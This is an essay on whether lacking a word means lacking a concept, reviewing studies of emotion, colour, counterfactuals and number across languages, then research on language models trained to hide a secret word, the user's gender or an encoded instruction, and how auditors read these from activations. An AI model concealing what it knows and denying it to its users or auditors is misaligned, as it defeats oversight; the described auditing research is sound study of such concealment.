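*The role of language in emotion*, a review in the same tradition as Lindquist and Gendron's, describes a task in which children put into a box only the faces that match an angry face. Two-year-olds put in all the unpleasant faces. At three and four, as children learn words such as "sad", they begin to leave out the sad and fearful faces. It is hard to tell from this whether the word or the distinction comes first, since a child may learn a word because she has begun to notice the difference. A more useful finding is that two- and three-year-olds sort faces more accurately into a box labelled with an emotion word than into one labelled with a picture of a face. Once a child knows the word, it seems to bring the category to mind better than one example does.

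The Maya speakers very probably have both concepts. They can describe what makes people angry or disgusted, and *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire* points out that speakers with few basic words often make fine distinctions by adding modifiers. But the matching task alone doesn't prove this, just as finding a pattern for an emotion in a language model's activations doesn't prove that the model has the concept.

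### What a task without words has to rule out

Participants can silently name things even when a task's instructions use no words. To check for this, researchers have them do a second, verbal task at the same time, such as repeating digits, and compare the results with those from an equally demanding second task that uses no words. If only the verbal task removes an effect, silent naming probably contributed to it.

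Debi Roberson and Jules Davidoff found in 2000 that verbal interference disrupted categorical perception, but non-verbal interference didn't. In later work on faces, the disruption occurred only when the interference trials were grouped in a block rather than mixed with others. Sauter suggests that words affect the decision people make after seeing a face rather than how the face looks to them. In the Maya experiment, silent naming with single words could not have helped speakers tell disgust from anger, because they had no separate words for the two.

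The pairs that participants compare must also differ by equal amounts. If two faces from different categories differ more than two faces from the same category, speakers of any language will find the first pair easier to tell apart. Researchers therefore blend the faces in equal steps.

Participants who misunderstand a task may give the wrong answer whatever concepts they have. *Vocal communication across cultures* criticises a study of emotion in voices by Gendron and colleagues, in which participants matched sounds to short stories, because the researchers did not confirm that everyone had understood the stories. In the face-sorting study, some of the Himba participants (fewer than a quarter) first sorted the photographs by who was in them, and the researchers had to repeat the instructions.

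An experimenter can also give too much help. If they repeat each story until it is clear and then give many examples, participants might learn a rough version of the category during the test. Passing would then show that they can learn the distinction quickly, not that they already had it.

### Plants, containers and ways of walking

Some of the oldest evidence comes from another Mayan language, Tzeltal. In *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies* (1968), Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven studied how Tzeltal speakers in the Mexican state of Chiapas classify plants. Tzeltal has names for broad groups such as trees and vines, and for many particular plants, but often not for the groups in between. The researchers asked people to sort plant names by similarity, pick the odd one out of three, and describe how plants differed. People kept forming the same intermediate groups, though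 they had no names for them.

Tzeltal has no everyday word for "plant", but its speakers use one form when they count plants of any kind and other forms when they count animals and people.

These groupings are closer to concepts than the face-matching results are, because people classified things they knew well and could say how those things differed. People may have invented the groups only because they were asked to make some, but the agreement between people and between methods makes this less likely, since groups invented on the spot should vary more.

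English speakers call some containers bottles and others jars, and other languages draw the lines elsewhere. *Where are the Concepts?*, by Malt, Gennari and colleagues, describes earlier work in which speakers of three languages named containers very differently but largely agreed on which ones were similar. Researchers found much the same with Belgian speakers of French and Dutch. If each word corresponded to a basic concept, speakers of different languages would have largely different basic concepts, and their similarity judgements should have differed about as much as the names they used.

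Malt and colleagues also point out that many psychologists identify concepts by listing English words, and that a Japanese psychologist would produce a different list. In an earlier experiment, *Talking About Walking* (2008), several of the same researchers showed video clips of someone on a treadmill to speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese. The four groups divided the gaits differently, but all of them changed words at about the point where the movement changes from a walk to a run. Malt and colleagues conclude that no single language reveals the shared understanding of these movements, though names from several languages together can reveal parts of it. Pooling names only works for distinctions that at least one language marks.

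Korean verbs distinguish tight fits from loose ones, which English verbs and prepositions mostly don't do. English speakers put an apple in a bowl and a cap on a pen, and their choice of "in" or "on" doesn't depend on how tightly the things fit. Korean speakers use *kkita* for a tight fit, whether one thing goes in or on the other, and *nehta* for putting something loosely into a container.

In *Conceptual precursors to language* (2004), Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether infants notice the difference between a tight and a loose fit. Five-month-olds from English-speaking homes watched an object go into a container, either tightly or loosely, until they lost interest. They then looked longer when the fit changed. When English-speaking adults judged how similar such events were, they paid little attention to the fit.

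So the infants didn't need Korean to notice the distinction between tight and loose fit, and the adults may have learned to pay less attention to it from speaking English. The adults still have the concept, since English speakers can say that a lid is tight and they think about fit when they try to get a cork back into a bottle. But they seem to lack the habit of treating fit as important when nobody has mentioned it.

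### Chinese counterfactuals

In *The Linguistic Shaping of Thought* (1981), the psychologist Alfred Bloom drew a conclusion from a missing grammatical form rather than a missing word. English has verb forms for what would have happened, as in "if he had known, he would have come". Chinese has no dedicated form for this, so speakers rely on words such as "if" and on context. Bloom proposed that this makes Chinese speakers less inclined to reason about situations they know to be false.

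Bloom tested this with a story about a European philosopher called Bier, who couldn't read Chinese. The story described what Bier would have discovered and written if he had been able to read it. Bloom then asked readers whether Bier had actually made these contributions. With one version of the story, nearly all the American readers understood that he hadn't, while few of the readers in Taiwan did.

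Terry Au challenged this in *Chinese and English counterfactuals* (1983). Au, a native Chinese speaker, thought Bloom's Chinese text was unidiomatic and hard to follow, so she revised the Bier story and wrote a new story in natural Chinese. Chinese speakers had little trouble with these stories. Bloom objected that they were easier than his, and because most of Au's participants were bilingual, he could also reply that they had learned this way of reasoning from English. But Au found that Chinese speakers who knew very little English also had little trouble, and Lisa Liu again found, in *Reasoning counterfactually in Chinese* (1985), that performance depended on the content and presentation of the story.

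Au's explanation is more convincing, because a lasting difference in how people reason shouldn't mostly disappear when someone improves the prose. Bloom thought he had given both groups the same story, but a good translation has to be as easy to read as the original as well as mean the same thing. Chinese speakers may still need more context to recognise a counterfactual, but that would be a fact about reading Chinese.

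### Colour

Colour is the most contested case. Languages differ greatly in how many colour words they have, and researchers can measure the colours themselves precisely.

Eric Lenneberg and John Roberts reported in 1953 that speakers of Zuni, a Native American language with one term for yellow and orange, had more trouble remembering these colours than English speakers did. The difference in vocabulary seemed to affect memory.

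Eleanor Rosch Heider's *Universals in color naming and memory* (1972) tested colour memory among the Dani of New Guinea, whose language has only two basic colour terms, roughly for dark, cool colours and light, warm ones. Heider showed each person a coloured chip, waited half a minute, and asked them to find it among 160 others. The Dani remembered fewer chips than Americans overall, but both groups did best with focal colours, the ones that speakers of many languages pick as the best red, the best green and so on. The Dani had no separate words for these colours, so their vocabulary could not explain why they remembered them better.

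In *Color categories are not universal* (2000), Roberson, Davies and Davidoff tried to replicate this with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. The Berinmo speakers also chose focal chips more often, both when they were right and when they were wrong. After the researchers allowed for this tendency, the memory advantage disappeared. A participant who favours bright, typical chips will get more of them right just by guessing, so a memory test has to take wrong answers into account.

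They also found an effect of language. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* recounts that Berinmo has one word, *nol*, for what English speakers call green and blue. Berinmo also has a boundary that English lacks, between *nol* and *wor*, which separates greens from a group that includes yellows. English speakers were better at telling apart or remembering colours across the boundary between blue and green, while Berinmo speakers were better across the boundary between *nol* and *wor*. Neither group had an advantage at the other's boundary, so it is hard to explain the results by one group being better at the task or one pair of colours being easier.

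This is much better evidence that words have an influence than the Zuni result, because the comparison works in both directions. But the effect is still only an advantage at a boundary, and a Berinmo speaker with no word for blue can see that the sky and a leaf are different colours.

Roberson and other researchers later compared colour naming with colour sorting in 17 languages. According to Malt and colleagues, that study found considerable similarity in how people grouped colours, despite large differences in naming. The two results are compatible if words sharpen some boundaries without changing most of the groupings. Sauter reports that infants perceive colour categories before they learn colour words, which suggests that the groupings do not originate in words. Learning the words seems to change which side of the brain is more involved.

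*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues, shows how a word might affect the way people tell colors apart. Russian has no single everyday word for all blues, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. The researchers tested about 50 people in the Boston area, roughly half of them native Russian speakers and the rest native English speakers. Each person saw a blue square above two others and chose the one that matched it. All three squares stayed in view, so nobody had to remember the colors.

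The Russian speakers were faster when the two choices fell on different sides of the line between *goluboy* and *siniy*. This advantage disappeared when they had to rehearse a string of digits silently, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. The English speakers had no such advantage in any condition. The Russian words seem to have affected performance because people were using them, perhaps without noticing, during the task.

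The English speakers did not lack the concept, since they matched the squares without trouble and can say "light blue" and "dark blue" when they need to. Having separate words for the two shades made a small difference to the Russian speakers' speed, and this difference disappeared when they had to rehearse a few digits. If vocabulary had permanently changed how they see blue, the difference should have remained during the rehearsal.

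### Features that are easy to name

So far, words have made people a little faster or more accurate with distinctions they could already see. Words may matter more when people have to find a distinction themselves. *The role of language in emotion* describes an experiment in which ten-month-old infants saw cartoon creatures with different tails, heads and other features. When all the creatures had the same name, the infants treated them as a single category.

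Names help adults learn categories too. In *Language Is Not Just for Talking* (2007), Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked people to learn which of two kinds of alien to approach and which to avoid. Everyone found out after each choice whether it was right, and some participants also learned a made-up name for each kind. Those participants learned to tell the two kinds apart faster, even though the names gave them no extra information.

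In their work on category learning, Lupyan and Zettersten compared features that are easy to name with features that are hard to name. English speakers sorted discs with coloured segments into two groups and had to work out which colours mattered. Some people got colours whose names most English speakers agree on, while others got colours that people name in many different ways. The researchers chose sets whose colours were about equally easy to tell apart by eye, so that the first group wouldn't have an easier time seeing the differences.

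People learned the groups better when the colours were easy to name. This may be because "the ones with red" is easy to remember, while someone who has to remember "the ones with that sort of greyish pink" may describe the same colour differently a minute later.

A missing word may leave some people without a concept, particularly when the distinction is hard to spot and nobody points it out. A common word may teach the distinction even to people who could not have noticed it themselves. Lupyan and Zettersten point out that blind English speakers learn the basic colour words. Lacking words may matter more for exact numbers, as studies of the Pirahã and Tsimane' suggest. In the experiment with the coloured discs, though, hard-to-name colours made the groups harder to learn, but not impossible.

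## People whose number words run out

In the studies of faces and colours, people without a word were at most a little slower or less accurate than people with one. Exact numbers above three or four seem to be different, because people who have no words for them make large, regular errors on some tasks that anyone who can count finds trivial. Number is the best-studied case in which people lack both the words and an ability, partly because psychologists already know a lot about how people judge quantities without counting.

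People have two ways of doing this, which they share with infants and many animals. They can keep track of up to three or four separate objects, and they can estimate the size of larger sets. If people try many times to put out a certain number of objects by estimating, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the number:

σ / μ = c

Here μ is the average answer, σ is the standard deviation, and c, the coefficient of variation, stays roughly constant. With c = 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.6 for a set of four and 1.5 for a set of ten.

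Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues explain in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (2012) that errors in counting follow a different pattern. Suppose someone counting has a small chance p of skipping each object. For n objects, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Dividing that by the average count, which is roughly n, gives a coefficient of variation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it is half as large for 16 objects as for four. With enough trials, researchers can often tell from the errors alone whether people were estimating or counting.

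### The Pirahã and one-to-one matching

About 700 Pirahã live along the Maici river in the Brazilian Amazon. The psychologist Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that their language had words only for roughly one, roughly two and many. *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number* (Frank, 2012) reviews Gordon's experiments. In the simplest one, people saw a line of objects and had to put out a matching line beside it. In harder versions, they saw the objects in a cluster or only for a moment. They made errors on every task, and the errors grew with the size of the set. The coefficient of variation was about 0.15 for sets of four or more, which suggests they were estimating.

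The errors on the simplest task were the most surprising. To match a line of objects, a person only has to put one object next to each object in the line, without knowing how many there are, so a poor memory for numbers shouldn't cause errors. Gordon concluded that without number words, the Pirahã had no concept of exact quantity, so they would see no important difference between seven objects and eight.

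However, Gordon had data from only four men for many of the tasks, and the AA batteries they used may have rolled on the uneven surface. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) therefore repeated the work in *Number as a cognitive technology*, starting with the number words. They showed ten Pirahã adults some spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the number rose from one to ten, people used *hói*, the supposed word for one, only for a single spool. When it fell from ten to one, some people used *hói* for as many as six. The word probably means something like "few". If so, the language has no word even for exactly one.

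The researchers then gave 14 adults matching tasks. An experimenter put out spools, and the participant had to put out the same number of uninflated balloons in a line. In the one-to-one task, the balloons went alongside an evenly spaced line of spools. In the uneven task, the spools formed irregular groups within the line. In the orthogonal task, the line of spools stretched away from the participant, at right angles to the balloons. In the hidden task, the experimenter covered the spools before the participant responded. The last task, called "nuts-in-a-can", used a cup that participants couldn't see into, and the experimenter added one spool at a time. The experimenters demonstrated most of the tasks with two and three spools and corrected any early mistakes.

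Participants matched the number exactly in 54 of 56 one-to-one trials and 50 of 56 uneven ones, but in only 24 of 56 trials in each of the orthogonal and hidden tasks. Nine of them also did the cup task and were right in 12 of 36 trials. The errors in these three harder tasks again fit the pattern of estimation.

After practising on sets of two and three, participants matched much larger sets exactly. They evidently understood that one balloon too many was a mistake, and Frank and colleagues conclude that the Pirahã have the concept of one without a word for it. But the researchers also acknowledge that anyone can do this task by putting one balloon next to each spool, without representing the total. The result is therefore evidence that the participants grasped the idea of an exact match, but not that they could think of a set as having exactly nine members.

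An experiment by Pierre Pica and colleagues (2004) makes it less likely that the Pirahã knew the totals in the harder tasks but had no way to express them. The researchers worked with the Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, who use number words consistently only up to about four. Participants saw objects go into a container and some come out, and had to give the number left. The answer was always zero, one or two, all of which they could have expressed. French participants were nearly perfect, but the Mundurukú made the errors typical of estimation. They seem to have had trouble keeping track of the larger number they started with.

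Researchers still disagree about the one-to-one task. The linguist Caleb Everett, who is not the Everett on Frank's team, tested 14 Pirahã adults from another village with Keren Madora. Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, reports that they scored exactly as Frank's participants had on the orthogonal and hidden tasks, with 24 of 56 correct on each, but got only 32 of 56 right on the one-to-one task. Everett thinks the results differed because Madora had earlier lived in the village where Frank's team worked and had taught people there to count with newly invented number words. Frank's team didn't know this. Frank replies that the villagers showed no sign of knowing such words when they described the spools, but allows that the lessons might have helped them find the matching strategy.

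Everett accepts that the explanation is uncertain. If it is right, the 54 correct matches show what people can do after some teaching, and exact matching may not come naturally without it. The matches would still show that people can keep the strategy even if they don't retain the words.

Everett also asked ten Pirahã adults to copy a given number of stomps. They all copied a single stomp correctly, but they answered two stomps with an average of 3.75. This is weak evidence about number words, because even infants can tell one from two. The participants may not have realised that they had to match the number of stomps.

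### English speakers who briefly cannot count

The Pirahã differ from English speakers in much more than vocabulary. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, took the opposite approach and made number words temporarily unavailable to people who knew them. Twenty English speakers from the Boston area did the five matching tasks while listening to radio news and repeating it aloud. In a pilot without the radio, people had simply counted and made no errors. The 2012 paper reports results for 35 English speakers:

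| Task | Pirahã, correct | English speakers repeating the news, correct |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 96% | 91% |
| Uneven | 89% | 97% |
| Orthogonal | 43% | 86% |
| Hidden | 43% | 84% |
| Nuts-in-a-can | 33% | 54% |

The two groups were most alike on the easiest task, one-to-one matching, and the hardest, the cup task. On the cup task, both groups' errors grew in proportion to the size of the set, as errors do when people estimate.

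The Boston participants had the concept of exactly nine but could not use it while they were talking, so failing the cup task isn't enough to show that a person lacks the concept. Unlike the Pirahã, who had no counting system, these English speakers could count again as soon as the radio stopped.

English speakers, though they could hardly count, did about twice as well as the Pirahã on the orthogonal and hidden tasks. Some said afterwards that they had divided the spools into small groups in their heads or matched the two lines piece by piece. People with years of schooling may have had more practice with such tricks, so the Pirahã scores on these two tasks may partly reflect a lack of practice rather than a lack of words.

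To rule out simple distraction as the cause of the errors, Frank and colleagues had 24 Stanford students watch dots flash up one at a time and reproduce the number by pressing a key. The students also had to remember either a string of consonants or a series of positions on a grid. The researchers had first adjusted both memory loads for each student until they interfered about equally with an unrelated visual search. Students got 86% of the dot trials right while remembering positions, and their mistakes looked like counting errors. They got 72% right while remembering consonants, and their mistakes looked like those of estimation. These figures exclude the nearly half of trials in which students forgot the consonants or positions, but including them gave much the same result.

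In another experiment with the cup, 15 people repeated the news at different stages. They were right 66% of the time if they talked only while the spools were going in, and 87% if they talked only while putting out the balloons. The difficulty was therefore mostly in getting an exact total of the spools.

### Tsimane' adults who can count to different numbers

The main objection to the Pirahã studies is that the Pirahã may do badly because exact large numbers don't matter much in their lives, and that their language may lack number words for the same reason. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* points out that they don't use money or units of measurement or keep track of their ages. Interrupting English speakers doesn't answer this objection. Comparing the Pirahã with people in Boston can't show whether culture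 or vocabulary is responsible either, because the two groups differ in both.

Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by comparing people within one culture. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, have a full set of number words, but numbers play little part in many of their lives. Trafton (2022) reports that they vary widely in how high they can count. Of the 30 adults in the study, half could count only to between 6 and 20, and the other half could count past 40. If a general indifference to numbers caused the errors, people from the same culture should make similar errors however high they could count. If missing number words caused them, each person's errors should begin near the highest number that person could count to.

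*We're only able to mentally represent an exact number if we have* (Young, 2022) describes the procedure, in which researchers laid out a line of white pebbles running away from the participant, who had to lay the same number of glass pebbles in a line running across. High counters began with ten pebbles, and low counters with two fewer than the highest number they could count to. After a correct match, the next line had two more pebbles, and after a mistake it had one fewer. The test ended after three failures with the same number, three correct matches of 20 or more, or 20 trials.

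Pitt and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the responses to find each person's switch point, the number at which they went from exact matching to estimating. In outline, the model finds the point that best separates a run of exact matches from a run of approximate ones. The first mistake is an unreliable guide to the switch point, because people who count sometimes slip and people who estimate are sometimes lucky. A person estimating a line of nine with a coefficient of 0.15 would put out exactly nine pebbles almost three times in ten. Suppose someone always matches lines of up to eight, but puts out eight, nine, ten or eleven pebbles for lines of nine and ten. Their switch point is probably about eight, even if one of their responses to a line of nine was correct.

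The low counters' switch points averaged 7 and never exceeded 11, while the high counters' averaged 28. All but one participant switched at or below the highest number they could count to.

The high counters' average of 28 must be partly an extrapolation, because under the stopping rule they would hardly have seen a line of more than about 25 pebbles. They could all count past 40, so the study did not test what happens when they run out of words. Even among the low counters, someone who can count to 20 and starts to estimate at 9 fits the claim but doesn't support it very strongly. The best evidence comes from people who could count only to 6 or 10 and began to estimate there.

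Schooling might also affect both counting and matching. O'Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians*, combined data on more than 800 Tsimane' children and found full counters only among those who had attended school. Lessons could teach children to care about exact quantities as well as to recite number words. That could explain why people who count higher match better overall, but it less naturally explains why each person's matching limit falls within the range they can count. The Tsimane' matching study is still the best evidence that number words themselves matter, because a general difference between cultures cannot explain its result.

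### Creating a concept or keeping track of a quantity

Researchers interpret these results in two ways. One is that number words create exact number concepts. *Exact number concepts depend on language*, a conference abstract on the Tsimane' experiment, supports "the Whorfian view that language can enable new conceptual abilities". The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed that children acquire these concepts by learning what the first few number words mean, noticing that each next word in the list stands for one more object, and extending the pattern to the rest of the list.

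On the other reading, number words are what Frank and colleagues call a "cognitive technology", a tool for keeping track of quantities. They let people remember an exact quantity and compare it with one they encounter later or somewhere else, but they don't replace the older ability to estimate, which English speakers still use when they can't count.

Part of this disagreement comes from using "exact number concept" for both the idea that adding or removing a single object changes how many there are and the concept of a particular number, such as nine. If having a concept of nine includes being able to remember that there were nine things, people who cannot tell after a few seconds whether a cup held nine spools or ten don't have much of one. They may still understand that one more spool changes how many there are. A tool can also give people an ability they didn't have before, and Pitt and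 colleagues themselves use the term "cognitive technology" while arguing that number words make exact large numbers possible.

It is harder to tell whether people understand exact equality before they can count. One-to-one matching tasks should reveal this, but the results conflict. Frank's Pirahã participants matched correctly 96% of the time, while Everett's did so 57% of the time. In the Tsimane' study, low counters got only 70% right on a version with parallel lines when there were more than five pebbles, while high counters made no mistakes on that version.

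Better evidence comes from deaf people in Nicaragua who never learned a conventional sign language and communicate with their families through gestures of their own, known as homesign. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found that these homesigners could not produce a consistent count or match larger sets reliably, though they could compare the values of banknotes and coins. The researchers also used a number gesture to tell them how many objects were in a box, then changed the contents. According to Frank's review, the homesigners almost always repeated the gesture if the number had stayed the same and never repeated it if the number had changed. Nearly all of them also chose a gesture for a larger number when an object had been added and a smaller number when one had been removed.

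The homesigners therefore seem to understand that a set has an exact number, even when they can't find out what it is. This supports the view that understanding exact equality doesn't depend on counting. It may still depend on symbols of some kind, since the homesigners had gestures for numbers and lived among people who count and use money.

Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas (2011) tested users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which developed over the last few decades as new schools brought deaf people together. Some older signers had never learned to count in it. They could do one-to-one matching but were much worse when the experimenter tapped out a number or dropped objects into a cup. They knew they were unsure, and had worked out rough ways to make change. Indifference probably doesn't explain their errors, because they handled money and played gambling games.

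The main contrary evidence is from Australia. Brian Butterworth and colleagues (2008) compared children aged four to seven who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa with English-speaking children from Melbourne. The groups did about equally well at remembering numbers of objects, adding them and matching them to sounds. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa as having no words for high exact numbers. It also reports that their speakers relied on how the objects were arranged, which the Melbourne children rarely did.

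Frank and colleagues object that the English-speaking children weren't using exact numbers either. These children got fewer than half of problems such as 3 + 1 right, and about a fifth of problems such as 5 + 3. Anindilyakwa also has a number system based on five, though people don't use it much. The objection is a good one, because a test can't show that number words are unnecessary if the children who know them don't use them. But the study does show that children can use the arrangement of objects to do some tasks that others do with words.

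The most recent evidence comes from Awetý, a language of central Brazil with 20 number words. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested 12 speakers on sets of up to 20. The speakers matched lines of blocks about 97% of the time and scattered blocks about 95% of the time. When they heard a random number of knocks and had to put out as many blocks, they got 88% right. Twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese did slightly better, but the differences were too small for firm conclusions.

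These results fit the Tsimane' study, but they don't test its main claim, since nobody saw a set larger than 20. The Awetý also count on their fingers and toes, and their expression for 20 means "our feet are complete". If they failed at 21, it would be hard to tell whether this was because they had no word for the number or because they had no more fingers and toes to count on.

### Tasks that need a symbol

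The cup task is hard without number words because the spools are out of sight and an estimate is too imprecise to distinguish nine from ten. In one-to-one matching, the spools stay on the table, so people can match them without remembering the exact total.

Symbols other than words could also preserve the total. People have used knotted strings and tally marks, and Young adds the pattern of beads on an abacus. Some trained people can calculate on an imagined abacus. If Pirahã adults had made a mark for each spool that went into the cup, they could presumably have matched the marks with balloons afterwards. The ability to keep a total is missing along with the words partly because most people have no other symbols ready.

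People also need a procedure for using their symbols. Speakers of Oksapmin, in Papua New Guinea, traditionally count along 27 parts of the body, from one hand over the head to the other. Geoffrey Saxe found in 1982 that people with little experience of money had trouble adding 8 and 6 this way. They could count the first eight body parts, but then lost track of when they had added six more. People who handled money more used the same words but had found ways around this, such as using the second arm to keep track of the second number.

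Reasoning about other people's beliefs may also depend on symbols. In a typical false-belief task, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and another person moves it. The participant has to predict where the first person will look for it, which means keeping both locations in mind and remembering which one the absent person believes is right. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave adolescent and adult users of Nicaraguan Sign Language a version of the task that needed little language. Adults who had learned an early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and generally did badly. Younger signers, who had learned a richer form, did better. Over the next two years, some of the adults began to use more mental-state signs, and they also got better at the task.

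These adults already had decades of experience with other people before they improved, so social experience alone had evidently not been enough. But the groups were small, and adults who learned the new signs presumably also had more conversations about what people think. Those conversations could have taught them to pay attention to beliefs, whether or not the signs themselves helped during the task.

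An experiment on hearing adults suggests that language also helps during the task itself. Frank and colleagues cite Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers (2007), who found that adults did worse on a non-verbal false-belief task while repeating speech, but not while doing a comparable non-verbal task. Frank and colleagues describe a similar result for finding one's way. Adults who lose their bearings in a room normally combine its shape with a landmark, such as a coloured wall. When they had to repeat speech, they relied on the shape alone, as rats and young children do. They could presumably still see the landmark but had trouble combining it with the room's shape.

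## Language models trained to hold back a word

The English speakers who repeated the radio news had the concept of exactly nine but briefly couldn't use it. By contrast, researchers can train a language model to use a concept constantly without ever writing the word for it. They choose the word, so they know from the start that the model has the concept, whereas researchers studying people were trying to find out whether the concept was present.

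### A game of hints

Cywiński and colleagues took their design from Taboo, a party game in which one player describes a word without saying it. They picked 20 common English nouns, each a single token, and trained a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B for each. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the training conversations, in which an assistant gives hints over three to five turns while a user asks for more or guesses wrongly. The secret word appears nowhere in these conversations, because the user never guesses it and the researchers checked the text for forbidden words.

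To produce hints like these, the model had to learn what concept they all described. It also learned not to say the word, even when someone guessed it.

Gemma surely had a concept of a smile before it was trained on the game. Training taught it to use that concept in its hints without using the word. In the worked example with Bayes' theorem, the chance of suppression was 20%, but here suppression is close to certain, so the word's absence is hardly evidence for or against Gemma having the concept.

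### Reading "smile" from the activations

To look for the word inside the model, the researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, about three quarters of the way through. They averaged each token's probability over the whole answer, excluded the tokens the model had written, and took the one or five most probable remaining tokens as guesses. The exclusion is fair because anyone who knows the rules of the game knows that the secret word isn't in the answer.

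In the model trained to hold back "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, though the model never wrote the word. Such peaks often occurred at small words like "a" and "the".

For the second reading, they applied a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features to the same layer. They averaged the strength of each feature over the answer and matched the strongest features to tokens. In an answer from the "smile" model, the feature for "smile" was strong on many different tokens. The autoencoder came from Gemma Scope, a collection trained on the ordinary Gemma 2 models before the game existed, which is another sign that the model already had the concept.

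For comparison, they asked for the word outright, tried more elaborate ways of prompting the model to reveal it, and showed the hints to another model, Gemma 3 12B, which had to guess. These are the results over ten tries for each secret word:

| Method | Word found in at least one of ten tries | Share of all tries that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 0% | 0% |
| Most effective prompting method | 70% | 57.5% |
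| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Another model guessed the word from the hints more accurately than either reading of the activations identified it, even when each reading was allowed five guesses and the other model only one. The hints were therefore behavioural evidence of the concept, alongside the missing word. The experiment shows that a concept can be active in a model that doesn't write the word for it, and the hints are at least as good evidence of this as the activations.

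The readings also have a weakness as evidence, because the researchers took them while the model was writing hints. Any model that understands hints about a smile, including the original Gemma, might well represent a smile when it reads them. A reading taken before the first hint would be better evidence.

### Three kinds of secret

The same group took such readings a few months later in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which also changed the training. The new models learned the game from a mixture with ten times as much unrelated chat as game data. In an earlier draft, the models trained without the chat, and their activations were so strongly biased towards the secret that the readings looked unrealistically good. The first set of "smile" models also trained only on the game, so their figures may be inflated too.

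In the first of the paper's three settings, the model again gives hints about a hidden word, which was "gold", "moon" or "flag". To check that the models had learned their words, the researchers asked each one for a clear hint about a word, without specifying which, and GPT-4 rated how well the hint fitted its hidden word. The original Gemma got similar ratings when it was told the word.

In the second setting, one version of the model answers as though the user is a woman and another as though the user is a man, but both deny knowing the user's gender. If someone asks how much iron they need, for example, the first version gives the usual figure for women, 18 mg a day, and the second gives the 8 mg recommended for men. In the third setting, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction, such as to reply in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal it.

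A much smaller model then played the part of an auditor. It saw one question and one answer, sometimes with a reading from the activations, and had to guess the secret. These are its results on ordinary questions, with no attempt to extract the secret:

| What the auditor saw | Hidden word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 42% | 52% | 24 |
| Plus tokens from the logit lens | 84% | 68% | 19 |
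| Plus tokens whose own vectors were closest to the activations | 85% | 56% | 49 |
| Plus descriptions of autoencoder features | 62% | 85% | 20 |
| Plus tokens closest to those features | 85% | 58% | 35 |

The last column gives a score out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came in meaning. In the gender setting, an auditor guessing at random would be right half the time.

Three of the four readings doubled the auditor's success rate at identifying the hidden word. They came from the markers that open the model's turn, before it had written any of its hint. The same readings from the original Gemma lowered the auditor's success rate to 30% or less. Training had therefore made the word active by the time the model began to answer.

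The gender result matters more for anyone who hopes to find what a transcript doesn't show. The researchers had chosen everyday questions, such as how to improve one's posture at a desk, for which the user's gender rarely affects the best answer. From the answers alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. Descriptions of autoencoder features raised its success rate to 85%. Even here, someone with many more answers, including one about iron, would presumably have worked out the secret from the answers alone.

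No single reading was best in all three settings. A list of tokens works well when the secret is itself a token. In the gender setting, the tokens closest to the activations sometimes pointed to both genders, which misled the auditor. The broader descriptions of features helped there.

### When a reading fails

The researchers also asked the models questions designed to make them state the secret word directly. The models mostly refused, and readings of the secret word then almost stopped working. The auditor found the word 1% of the time from the refusals alone and 4% of the time with the best reading.

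The models and secret words were the same, so the failure can't mean that the models lacked the concept. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a request without using the secret. It needs the concept of gold to give a hint about gold, but it can give the same refusal whatever the secret word is. The models probably had the concept but weren't using it when they refused.

In the gender setting, refusals made no such difference, and the auditor still reached 87% with the best reading. The researchers took that reading from words such as "my" in the user's question, which the model processes before it starts to refuse. Prompting methods did better, succeeding more than 95% of the time for the user's gender and for the encoded instruction, but they too found the hidden word less than a tenth of the time.

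A reading can also fail because of the reader. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) repeated the game with Qwen3-8B and the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Their main reader was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the exact word 93% of the time when the secret-keeping model was giving hints. Models trained to refuse were harder to read, as in the earlier work.

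Training an oracle on the activations of the model it was going to read made it much worse at finding the secret word, though one would expect this to help. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the game, the ordinary oracle found the word 94% of the time, averaged over several kinds of prompt. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret found it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret found it 35% of the time. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at reporting "leaf" in particular. When it read a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", it gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf".

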